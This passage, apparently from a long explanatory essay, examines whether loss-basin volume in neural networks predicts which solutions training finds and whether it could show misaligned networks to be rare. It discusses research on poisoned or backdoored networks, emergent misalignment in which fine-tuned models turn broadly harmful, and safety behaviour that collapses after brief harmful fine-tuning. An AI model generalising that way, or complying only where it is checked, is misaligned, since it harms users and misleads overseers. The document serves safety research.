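Scherlis and Belrose pointed out that this formula measures the largest star-shaped region around the trained network, which contains a point only if the loss stays below the threshold along the whole straight line from the network to that point. For the one-unit network 3 · ReLU(2x), such a region leaves out nearly all of the endless strip of weights whose product lies between 5.9 and 6.1. Every straight line from the point where both weights are √6 leaves the strip within a distance of about 1.1. Fan and colleagues count this as a flaw, but they also suggest that the volume close to one network may be more informative than the volume of the whole basin, because a basin can contain networks with very different test losses.

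Scherlis and Belrose replaced the loss with the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs, which is zero at the starting point and can be computed without the correct answers. They also replaced ordinary volume with prior volume, which is measured under the bell curve from which the initial weights are drawn. Each direction then contributes an integral of that bell curve along the line instead of rⁿ, and the total is finite even if some lines never reach an edge.

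### Why random directions undershoot

The average in the formula is correct if it covers every direction, but a sample of directions nearly always gives far too small a volume. Scherlis and Belrose explain this with an ellipsoid whose radii are R₁, …, Rₙ. In the direction of a vector u of length 1, the distance r to the edge satisfies

1/r² = u₁²/R₁² + u₂²/R₂² + … + uₙ²/Rₙ².

The squares u₁², …, uₙ² add up to 1. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction spreads this total fairly evenly across the axes, so 1/r² is close to the average of 1/R₁², …, 1/Rₙ². This means r² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared radii, which the short axes dominate. But the volume depends on the product of the radii, so the right value for r is their geometric mean, the n-th root of that product. The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean and is often much smaller.

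If half the radii are 1 and the other half are 0.1, almost every random direction gives r ≈ 0.141, while the geometric mean is 0.316, so the radius is too small by a factor of 2.25. Pythia 31M has 31 million weights, so the volume is too small by a factor of 2.25 to the power of 31 million, or about 10.9 million orders of magnitude.

The missing volume lies along directions close to the long axes, and random sampling almost never picks such a direction. Taking more samples hardly helps. In a network with 4,810 weights, a direction whose radius is 1% longer than another's contributes 6 × 10²⁰ times as much to the average. When Scherlis and Belrose sampled 3,000 directions in a network of this size, the largest value alone determined almost the whole estimate.

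The calculation also connects the radial method to the curvature measures that Hebbar criticised. Curvature is proportional to 1/R², so a method that in practice averages 1/R² measures the sum of the curvatures, not their product. Hebbar made the same criticism of the sampling method, and added that when the region is infinite, the typical estimate keeps growing with more samples.

### Stretching the space first

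To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose favour directions close to the long axes. They multiply each random vector u by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, and measure the distance r to the edge in the direction of v = Pu. Then they use (r/|v|)ⁿ in place of rⁿ, where |v| is the length of v. This is equivalent to stretching weight space in some directions and squeezing it in others before measuring. P has a determinant of 1, so volumes stay the same.

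In the example, the ideal preconditioner stretches the short axes and squeezes the long ones, each by a factor of √10. Every radius then equals 0.316, so measuring the radius in a single direction gives the exact volume. Finding the ideal matrix for a real network would require already knowing the region's shape. The Hessian would be a good guide if the region were an ellipsoid, but for Pythia 31M it has about 10¹⁵ entries.

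Scherlis and Belrose therefore approximate the curvature with the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which Adam, a popular variant of SGD, already keeps during training. On Pythia 31M, this raised the estimate by more than extra sampling plausibly could have. On the network with 4,810 weights, it worked about as well as the true curvature for each weight. Surprisingly, the full Hessian, which also describes how weights interact, did hardly better than no preconditioner. They suspect this is because the flattest directions close to the network are slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region.

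Two preconditioners can be compared without knowing the true volume, because the larger of their estimates for the same region is almost certainly the better one. An estimate is never negative, and its average over all possible samples is the true volume, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds the true volume by a factor of k or more with probability at most 1/k. An overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude therefore has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while underestimates by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude are normal.

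This argument requires correct radii. Scherlis and Belrose use binary search to find the edge of the region along each line. If a line leaves the region and re-enters it, the search can return a later crossing and overestimate the radius. *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings* (2026), a physics paper, reports this behaviour in another high-dimensional problem, where straight lines from the minimum of a basin repeatedly leave the basin and come back. Regions with a small KL divergence may have simpler shapes, and Scherlis and Belrose chose these regions partly because they expected them to be compact.

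### Thirty-nine bits per weight

This method gives the figure of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, using a threshold of 0.01 nats on the KL divergence averaged over 20 passages of text (10,926 tokens in total). The figure corresponds to 360,000,000 × log₂ 10, or about 1.2 billion bits, which is about 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights.

This result is odd, because specifying a whole region of similar networks should take fewer bits than specifying one exact setting of the weights. Computers normally store a weight in 16 or 32 bits. At 16 bits per weight, an exact setting takes 496 million bits, but the estimate implies that the region takes more than twice as many.

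The strict threshold explains little of the excess. On Pythia, the estimated volume grew roughly in proportion to the threshold raised to the power n/2, as it would for a perfect bowl. Allowing ten times the KL divergence would therefore save only 1.7 bits per weight. (The power n/2 doesn't show that the region lacks flat directions. Nearly every random direction includes some steep ones, so in a bowl each sampled radius grows with the square root of the threshold, however many directions are flat.)

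The figure is probably high partly because the method underestimates the volume. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are. But leaving out reordered copies of the network has almost no effect. Including all 10^55,109 orderings of ResNet50 would change the number of digits by only about 55,000 out of 360 million.

The other likely reason is that the initial bell curve fits trained weights badly. The earlier formula for a noisy weight's contribution gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Rounding to a common 16-bit format changes a weight by up to about one part in 2,000, which normally has little effect on a language model's outputs. A weight near zero that tolerates noise of σ/2,000 contributes 7.1 nats, or about 10 bits. If training has moved the weight to six times σ, the distance adds another 18 nats, or 26 bits. Weights with a typical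 size slightly above six times σ would account for all 39 bits.

With a bell curve six times as wide, the same weight would take about 14 bits instead of 36. The wider curve would be a legitimate prior if fixed in advance, but the result would no longer be the probability that this network's initialisation produces the behaviour. Centring the curve on the trained weights would remove the penalty for distance. EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, notes that work on the local learning coefficient centres it there. That curve depends on the training data, so it can't serve as the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound.

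The two reasons can also combine. Suppose training has moved a weight far from zero, but the weight has no effect on behaviour. The true region then contains every value of that weight, including those near zero, so the weight's distance from zero should not reduce the volume. But a typical random line reaches the region's edge in some steep direction before this weight has changed much. The estimated volume is therefore reduced as much as if the weight had to stay far from zero.

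Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume differently, by sampling networks at a series of temperatures and adding up the results, much as Maurer and colleagues did for the Gibbs posterior. This would be slower, but it could provide a reference value to help determine how large the error is.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoid star-shaped regions altogether. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so that volume is simply a count of settings. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, estimates the number g of settings for each combination of training and test accuracy:

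1. Flip a few random weights and calculate the new accuracies.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this is above 1.
3. Raise the estimate of g for the current combination, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, repeat with smaller adjustments to g.

The result gives the relative number of settings for each combination, wherever in weight space they lie. But the method takes a lot of computation, because every step requires a pass through the full training and test sets. Pakman and colleagues used at most 600 training images. The method also sorts networks only by a chosen score, so measuring the volume of misaligned networks would require a test that can identify them.

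### Does the volume depend on how one writes the weights?

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the more basic objection that the same function can look flat or sharp depending on how it is expressed in weights. They showed that rescaling a ReLU network, besides making ordinary volume infinite, can make the largest curvature arbitrarily high. For example, if the one-unit network with weights w₁ and w₂ has the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 6)², its curvature across the strip of solutions is w₁² + w₂². This is 13 for weights of 2 and 3 but about 400 for the equivalent weights of 20 and 0.3.

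Star-shaped volumes are less sensitive to rescaling. Fan and colleagues give an example in which rescaling leaves the volume unchanged, because it stretches the region in one direction as much as it squeezes it in another. The stretching and squeezing no longer cancel if a hidden unit has more incoming than outgoing weights. If it has 784 incoming weights (one for each pixel of an MNIST image) and 10 outgoing, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the star-shaped volume by 2⁷⁷⁴, or about 10²³³. Even with a bell-curve prior, rescaled copies of a network can have different local volumes. Only the total prior volume of a function avoids this problem, because it includes all the copies.

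Dinh and colleagues also considered changing the coordinates used to describe the weights. Suppose a network has one positive weight w, and it works well if w is within 0.1 of either 1 or 10. Both intervals have a width of 0.2. In terms of ln w, the interval around 1 is still about 0.2 wide, but the one around 10 is only about 0.02 wide. In terms of w², the widths are 0.4 and 4. Either interval can therefore look ten times as wide as the other, even though the networks haven't changed.

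Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, reply that this happens only if one changes the coordinates without changing the measure to match. Let p(w) be the prior density of w. In new coordinates η, the density has to become

p(w(η)) · |dw/dη|,

where the second factor corrects for the stretching. If w is uniform between 0 and 20, each interval has a probability of 0.2/20, or 1%. In terms of η = ln w, the density is e^η/20, which is ten times as high around the second interval as around the first. The second interval is a tenth as wide, so both still have a probability of 1%. Dinh and colleagues themselves noted that KL divergence, unlike flatness, doesn't depend on the coordinates.

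Kristiadi and colleagues fix the determinant of the Hessian in a similar way, by transforming the weights and the rule for measuring distance between weight settings together. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) likewise argues that flatness is meaningful only relative to a particular parameter space.

The reply answers the objection about coordinates but doesn't settle which prior to use. One engineer could draw w uniformly and another ln w uniformly without either making a mistake, yet the second engineer's initial weights really would land in the interval around 1 ten times as often as in the one around 10. Kristiadi and colleagues also leave the rescaling symmetries for other work, so the differences between rescaled copies remain.

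### What an underestimate can prove

A PAC-Bayes bound is still valid if the volume estimate is too low. The penalty for the prior restricted to a region of volume V is ln(1/V), so using a smaller number in place of V only makes the bound looser. To allow for the rare overestimate, one can add ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the penalty, because the true volume is more than a hundredth of the estimate with at least 99% probability.

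However, the resulting bound would be very loose for Pythia 31M, with a complexity term of about 829 million nats. Even if every network in the region made no errors, the kl form would need about 1.2 billion independent examples to guarantee an error rate below 50%. Using the length of the 16-bit file instead would reduce the complexity term to 344 million nats.

Showing that an unwanted region is small requires an upper limit on its volume, which an underestimate can't supply. For example, an ellipsoid with half its radii equal to 1 and half equal to 0.1 has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.316. In 31 million dimensions, the radial method without a preconditioner would nevertheless estimate the ellipsoid's volume to be about 10.9 million orders of magnitude smaller than the ball's. If the ellipsoid contained misaligned networks and the ball contained wanted ones, the estimates would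 make misalignment look overwhelmingly unlikely when the two outcomes were equally likely.

Fan and colleagues argue that comparisons can still be useful when the differences between basins are larger than the errors. They found the same trends with 50 random directions as with 500, which shows that the estimates are repeatable. But both samples could have the same bias, because nearly all random directions miss the long axes. A preconditioner reduces this bias by an unknown amount that may differ between networks, so Scherlis and Belrose also report estimates made without one.

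Even an exact measurement would cover only the region around a network that somebody already has. A developer could train one misaligned network, find that its region is tiny, and still not know how many other regions contain misaligned networks.

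## Do larger basins hold better-behaved networks?

Larger basins don't reliably hold better-behaved networks. Networks that researchers trained to fail on new inputs have smaller basins than ordinary ones, but networks trained on more data also have smaller basins, and they make fewer mistakes. In one set of experiments on language models, the more broadly harmful solution withstood noise better. Basin size seems to depend mostly on how precisely the weights have to be set to produce a network's behaviour, which may have little to do with what people want from the network.

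### What singular learning theory predicts

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes where a Bayesian posterior concentrates when many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. Its local learning coefficient, λ, measures how constrained a solution is. (Hebbar's volume formula used the same letter for curvature.) Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a solution in which the loss is at most c above the solution's loss. As c approaches zero, V(c) shrinks roughly in proportion to c^λ, so it shrinks more slowly when λ is lower.

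If a single weight x has loss x², the region is 2√c wide, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, the region is 2c^(1/4) wide and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, so the loss x₁² + x₂² in a network with three weights has λ = 1, while an ordinary bowl in three dimensions has λ = 3/2. Rescaling a ReLU network can change the curvature greatly but leaves λ unchanged. In the one-unit network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 6)², λ is 1/2 both at weights of 2 and 3 and at weights of 20 and 0.3, because the loss depends only on the product of the weights.

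To see how λ affects the posterior, suppose that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the right answers. After n examples, the posterior multiplies the prior density of each weight setting by exp(−n · loss). Settings with a loss much more than 1/n above the minimum then hardly count, so a basin contributes about exp(−nℓ) · V(1/n), where ℓ is the loss at its lowest point. V(1/n) is roughly n^−λ. If Z is the basin's total contribution, its negative logarithm, known as the free energy, is

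−ln Z ≈ n · ℓ + λ · ln n.

The basin with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

If two solutions have equal loss and learning coefficients λ of 10 and 12, then with n = 10⁴ the first is n^(12−10) = 10⁸ times as probable under the posterior. This estimate ignores lower-order terms, which include the prior density at each solution and the constant that multiplies c^λ in V(c). A constant 10⁸ times as large for the second solution would cancel the first's advantage. In large networks, where estimated volumes differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, such constants could easily matter more than λ.

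The advantage of the solution with the lower λ grows with n. In Ebtekar and colleagues' example, the odds between the two functions were the same at any n because each function had a fixed prior probability. Here the weights are continuous, and slightly worse settings surround each solution. More data rule out more of these settings, but do so more slowly around the solution with the lower λ.

The definition of λ does not refer to what people want. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference for low λ could even favour misalignment. Human values involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions, so a network that represents them properly may need tightly constrained weights. A shortcut that complies on most training inputs could have a lower λ, and the posterior can then favour it even if it fits the data slightly worse.

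For example, suppose the shortcut has λ = 10 and the intended solution has λ = 12, but the shortcut's loss is higher by 0.001 nats per example. The posterior favours the shortcut as long as

n / ln n < (12 − 10) / 0.001 = 2,000,

which holds up to about 19,800 examples. At 10,000 examples the shortcut is about 4,500 times as probable as the intended solution. At 100,000 the intended solution is ahead by a factor of about 10³³. More data correct the problem here because the shortcut makes detectable mistakes in training. If it made none, more data would only increase its advantage.

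Better-behaved networks could also have larger basins. A network that behaves well until some condition changes has to represent the condition and both kinds of behaviour, which might constrain its weights more. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a reason to expect shortcuts to be simpler, but report no measurements comparing aligned and misaligned solutions.

Networks in the same basin may also behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, because the loss that defines λ covers only the training distribution. Weights that matter only on other inputs, like those attached to pixels that are always blank in training, add nothing to λ. A low λ therefore doesn't rule out such differences, and the more weights the training data leave free, the more room there is for them.

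### Simple policies in reinforcement learning

The free energy formula originally applied to learning from independent examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives rewards. In this version, regret replaces loss, and n is the number of times the agent has attempted the task. Regret is the gap between the best available expected reward and the policy's own. A Bayesian learner can then favour a simple policy with higher regret over a complex one with lower regret, up to a critical n. The equation for the critical n is the same as in the shortcut example, with the difference in regret replacing the difference in loss.

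The simple policy in such a comparison isn't the best one available, and for such policies the theorem needs an additional condition that has to be checked case by case. The proof is also limited to an idealised posterior, whose exact connection to SGD is still unknown.

Elliott and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on a network that learned to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In one example, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the others. The network first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to go straight to the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could do so on the way. Finally, it learned to go directly to the cheese. At each transition, the regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose.

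A mouse that always heads for the top left looks competent whenever the cheese is there. In this experiment, that policy had a lower λ than the one the designers wanted, so the less constrained solution was the worse one. Further training replaced it because the cheese was often somewhere else.

After the network had learned to go directly to the cheese, the estimated λ gradually fell in every run, although the policy hardly changed. So λ can differ between networks that do the same thing. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) proved a related result for Turing machines, simple mathematical models of computer programs. They allowed each entry in a program's code to be misread with some probability, which turns the separate programs into points in a continuous space. Programs that compute the same function can have different geometry around them in this space. For instance,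 building error correction into a program limits how high its λ can be, because many small errors no longer affect the output. A low λ can therefore reflect a robust implementation rather than a simple or desirable behaviour.

### Poisoned networks

The most direct evidence that bad networks have small basins comes from poisoned networks, which fit the training set but fail on other data, like those in Tom Goldstein and colleagues' experiment. Huang and colleagues compared the basin volumes of poisoned and normal networks on a toy problem, classifying points arranged in a spiral, and on photographs of house numbers. The poisoned networks had much smaller basins in both cases.

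Scherlis and Belrose repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a network of 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network again had a smaller volume, both with and without their correction for flat directions. They measured the volume on 1,024 held-out images, which included none of the poison images that the network had learned to get wrong. They also found the difference using ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

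That last result is encouraging for safety, because a volume estimate can reveal something about a network that its answers on the same images don't. Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) or scheming. But the unknown errors in both estimates make the comparison less certain.

For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on the validation and poison images also began to diverge sharply. Scherlis and Belrose think that poisoning at first just slowed the network's learning, which left its weights less constrained. The volume of Pythia 31M also fell throughout training, rapidly at first and then more smoothly, as the model got better at predicting text. Choosing the checkpoint with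 the largest volume would therefore select one that had learned very little.

Poisoned networks are also an extreme kind of bad network. They have to get one set of images wrong while getting similar-looking ones right, which probably takes precisely tuned weights. A misaligned function may need only one extra rule, such as answering zero when both numbers are 9,900 or above. Such a rule could reduce basin volume much less, and poisoning experiments don't measure that reduction.

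### More data, smaller basins

A poisoned network must fit extra data, which might shrink its basin even if the labels were correct. Fan and colleagues tested this by adding correctly labelled examples instead. They trained some networks on small samples and others on larger sets that contained those samples, then measured each network's basin using its loss on the small sample.

Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on more data had smaller basins, even though they were much more accurate on test images. On MNIST, a network trained on all 60,000 images classified 97.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 67.5% for one trained on only 60. Both fitted the 60 images, but the more accurate network had the smaller basin when volume was measured on those images. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 75.5% with the full training set and 23.0% with a thousandth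 of it, and the more accurate network again had the smaller basin.

Adding a small number of wrongly labelled examples shrank the volume much more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, though, a few of the lightly poisoned networks had volumes as large as those of normal networks. Most small basins probably hold poor networks, but the best networks also have small basins, so size alone doesn't distinguish good networks from poor ones.

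Volume depends heavily on which examples someone uses to define the basin. On image data, Fan and colleagues found that the largest distance from the trained weights to the edge of the basin, r, followed a power law in the number D of training examples:

r ∝ D^α,

with α between about −0.09 and −0.37 for the networks they tried. At α = −0.18, a thousandfold increase in data reduces r to about 29% of its former value. In a network with 100,000 weights, that would shrink the volume by about 54,000 orders of magnitude. Basins that had been large on little data shrank fastest, because the networks in them made mistakes on the new examples. The networks from larger data sets then had the largest basins that were left.

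The conflict remains even among networks trained on the same data. On image tasks, smaller batches led to larger basins and better test accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that tries to keep the loss low throughout a neighbourhood of the weights. But on a task based on the remainders left after division by 97, basin volume fell steadily as training was extended from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, while test accuracy rose dramatically and training loss hardly changed. Earlier work on this task found that such networks end up with a simple method that uses the task's cyclic structure, so evidently a method can be simple to describe and still need precisely set weights.

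### Broad and narrow misalignment

Test accuracy is only one kind of good behaviour. Research on emergent misalignment bears more directly on whether stable solutions are safe. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice may recommend unnecessary surgery for profit, but it may also make sexist remarks or declare AI superior to humans. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models don't learn only the narrow task.

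They used GPT-4o to write harmless questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the wrong answers. To measure general misalignment, they asked the models open-ended questions and had a language model grade the replies. Every model they tested became broadly misaligned. In early experiments with 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

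Getting a model to be harmful only about medicine was surprisingly hard. Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't work. General misalignment still appeared when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and when the team diluted the bad advice enough to remove the misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The team succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss that was a large multiple of the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on questions from other fields. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

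The team could then compare a narrow solution with a general one. They restricted training to one layer in the middle of a 48-layer model and tried three kinds of change: adding a fixed vector to the layer's activations, and LoRA updates of two sizes. The general solution came out ahead on two measures in all three cases:

- **Efficiency.** It reached a lower loss on the bad medical advice, and typically needed a smaller change to the model to do so.
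- **Stability.** Its loss rose more slowly when the team mixed random noise into the learned change.

When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the general one. This suggests that the narrow solution had no basin of its own under the ordinary training loss and that the penalty had been holding it in place.

The general solution's lower loss directly favours it in the free energy formula. Its smaller change would also give it more weight under a bell-curve prior centred on the original model. The noise test is harder to translate into volume because the team scaled the noise to the size of the learned change, so at the same setting a smaller change received less noise in absolute terms. They didn't estimate the volume of either basin, so the experiment doesn't establish that the general one is larger. It does show that the more harmful solution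 can be both more stable and more efficient.

Nobody would want either solution, because a well-behaved model would have contradicted the training data. The experiment is therefore little evidence about whether aligned solutions are more or less stable than misaligned ones when both fit the data. But it undermines the hope that training on flawed data will damage behaviour only on the subject of that data. Although that is the smallest change in behaviour, it can require a larger change in the weights.

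One possible explanation is that a narrow solution depends on identifying which questions are medical, and mistakes in doing so raise the loss sharply. Suppose a model always gives a training answer's next token a probability of 0.5. Its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A second model gives the token a probability of 0.8 nine times out of ten, but only 0.001 the tenth time, when it fails to recognise the subject. Its average probability is higher, at 0.72, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.89 nats. However, language models are good at recognising medical questions, so they should rarely make such mistakes, which weakens this explanation.

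Other evidence partly supports the idea that the general solution is hard to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task to look for alternative solutions. They found no strong runs that fitted the data as well while staying better aligned on other subjects. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested. In slides for a talk about their study, Soligo and colleagues say their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise.

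### Safety basins in language models

A basin can also be defined by a model's safety score instead of its loss. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B. They then tested whether the models still responded safely to the harmful requests in AdvBench and could still do mathematics, write code and answer general questions. The scores hardly changed up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. Larger models in the Qwen family had wider basins, while the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had no clear basin.

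The width of a safety basin measures how well a model's safe responses survive random changes to its weights, not how safe the model is. A model that reliably gave harmful answers might also have a wide basin, and a dangerous behaviour that AdvBench doesn't test wouldn't affect the measured width. In Llama and Qwen, safety survived about as much noise as general ability did, but in Mistral it failed at a much lower noise level.

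For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged at a chosen noise level. But when they searched for the worst direction, a very short step in that direction destroyed the model's abilities. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples also made its safety collapse, while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

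Chen and colleagues also derived a guarantee that covers every direction, using the same smoothing technique that Mustafa and colleagues applied to images. Suppose someone adds fresh noise of standard deviation σ to every weight before using the model, and the noisy model has an average safety score of p. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance d, the noisy fine-tuned model has an average score of at least

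Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of z. For Qwen2.5-7B they found that p was at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. Taking p = 0.9, the guaranteed score is 83% at a distance of 0.001 and falls to 50% at about 0.0038.

These distances are tiny for a model with some seven billion weights. Changing every weight by 0.000001 gives a total distance of about 0.08, more than 20 times what even the 50% guarantee allows. The random noise moves the weights by about 250, some 65,000 times as far as that guarantee allows, and still leaves an average score of at least 90%. The noise does so little harm because it spreads over billions of directions, and very little of it points towards unsafe behaviour.

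Training with added noise can widen the basin. Chen and colleagues widened the basin of a 127-million-parameter language model this way, and the model then lost less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it on new data. The guarantee covers a distance proportional to σ, so that distance would still be very short unless the basin became thousands of times as wide.

Unsafe networks can therefore make up a small share of the volume around a safe model and still be only a few training steps away. A limit on that share would protect the model against random changes to its weights, but it might not protect against further training, because gradient descent doesn't move the weights in a random direction.

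## Does gradient descent pick functions in proportion to their volume?

In small classifiers, gradient descent picks common functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Nobody has been able to check whether this holds for very rare functions, and a guarantee that misaligned networks are very unlikely depends on those functions. So even a proof that misaligned networks take up very little volume would not show that training seldom produces them.

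The volume hypothesis is the idea that volume largely determines which solution training finds. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* to explain why networks do well on new data. If good solutions take up much more of weight space than bad ones, SGD needs no special bias towards good solutions to find them.

### Three versions of the claim

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. In the strongest version, training is exact sampling from the Bayesian posterior, so the chance of ending at particular weights depends only on their prior density and loss.

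A network with two weights, x and y, and a loss of ½(x² + 100y²) shows why SGD does not pick functions in proportion to their volume. The curvature is 1 along x and 100 along y. A posterior that strongly favours low loss is ten times as wide along x as along y, because its width is proportional to 1/√curvature. Gradient descent in very small steps multiplies each weight by e^(−curvature · t), where t is the training time. If both weights start with a standard deviation of 1, then at t = 0.1 the spread is 0.90 along x and 0.000045 along y. The trained distribution is therefore about 20,000 times as wide along x as along y, and its mismatch with the posterior grows with further training.

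Random batches add noise, which stops the distribution from collapsing completely. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, the widths would eventually settle at the posterior's ratio of ten to one. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a variant of SGD, is designed to add this kind of noise. But the noise from random batches is stronger in steep directions. If its variance is proportional to the curvature, the distribution ends up equally wide along x and y.

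Langevin dynamics satisfies the strong version only if it runs long enough that its distribution no longer depends on where it started. To move between basins, it has to climb the barrier between them, which takes a time that grows roughly exponentially with β times the barrier's height. If that product is 100, the wait is on the order of e^100, or 10^43, steps. Scherlis and Belrose therefore call the required times unrealistic for deep networks.

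In their second version, which applies only between basins, the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior volume of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to that region. For gradient descent without noise, this is true almost by definition. But the posterior depends on the volume of the low-loss region itself, which can be much smaller than its basin of attraction. For example, suppose a single weight starts anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal probability, and the loss is low in two narrow valleys of the same width, at 1 and 9, with a hilltop between them at 3. The posterior gives each valley a probability of 1/2, but gradient descent reaches the left one from 30% of starting points and the right one from 70%.

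The third version treats volume as merely the main influence. For two sets of low-loss networks A and B,

Pr(A)/Pr(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) · (mean density in A / mean density in B),

where the density says how many times as likely training is to end at a given setting as random initialisation is to produce it. The hypothesis is that the volume ratio matters more than the density ratio. If A has 10^20 times the volume of B and training favours B by a factor of 1,000, A is still 10^17 times as likely. Scherlis and Belrose endorse this version for suitable choices of A and B.

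Each volume here is the total across all basins of one kind of solution. Fan and colleagues point out that there could be very flat minima that training never finds, because many small basins can have more total volume than one large basin.

### Counting the functions that SGD finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared a function's posterior probability with the probability that training finds it. To keep the functions countable, they treated two networks as the same function if both fitted the training data and gave the same labels to a small test set, usually 100 images. With two possible labels, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, such functions.

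To estimate the first probability, they trained a network from random weights until it got every training label right, then recorded the labels it gave the test inputs. They repeated this between 10,000 and a million times and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated the posterior with the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks. With a squared-error loss, they could sample from it directly. With cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classifiers, they had to use expectation propagation, which is less accurate.

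Their main experiment used 10,000 MNIST images, labelled odd or even, and a fully connected network with about 1.85 million weights. They compared a million SGD runs with a million posterior samples. The probabilities of common functions under SGD and under the posterior typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is close given that the average function has a probability of about 10^−30. The same few dozen functions made up 90% of both distributions, and the average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

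They also found strong correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and weaker ones for a network that classified film reviews and another that classified radar signals. Other optimisers, including Adam, gave similar results on MNIST. The agreement became closer as they increased the MNIST training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

Mingard and colleagues attribute the match to the enormous range of volumes. When one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, SGD can distort the odds a great deal without changing which one it finds. If so, the match should get worse when volumes are more equal. It did when they randomised 20% of the training labels, which made the posterior much less concentrated on a few functions. Test error was 13.4% for gradient training and 5.8% for the posterior. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of what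 training produced. Real training data often contain wrong labels, so this exception could matter in practice.

The results also depended on training settings. With Adam and cross-entropy, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.1% to 2.7%, with the same prior and data. An idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's probability. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that methods like Adam partly undo the parameter-function map's bias towards simple functions, which might explain why they often do worse than SGD on new data.

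The experiment can't measure probabilities far below one in a million, because it had only a million runs. Mingard and colleagues estimated posterior probabilities for functions with any number of test errors, and these probabilities vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. For SGD, they could only conjecture that the pattern continues.

Even in the main experiment, the posterior and SGD disagree somewhat about less common functions. The comparison included 913 functions that both methods had found, which made up 99.96% of the posterior and 97.70% of SGD's distribution. All other functions had a total probability of 0.04% under the posterior and 2.3% under SGD, almost 60 times as much.

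*Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, an online post, argues that this research matters for alignment because people need to predict how networks will behave in new situations. A reader's review below the post treats training as a draw from the posterior and calls this "a great approximation to work with analytically". The approximation is fair for predicting a typical result of training on clean data, but much less safe for comparing two functions that agree on almost everything, like addition and the version that fails on large numbers. Their volumes might differ by only a modest factor, and then SGD's own biases could determine which one training finds.

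### Guessing weights at random

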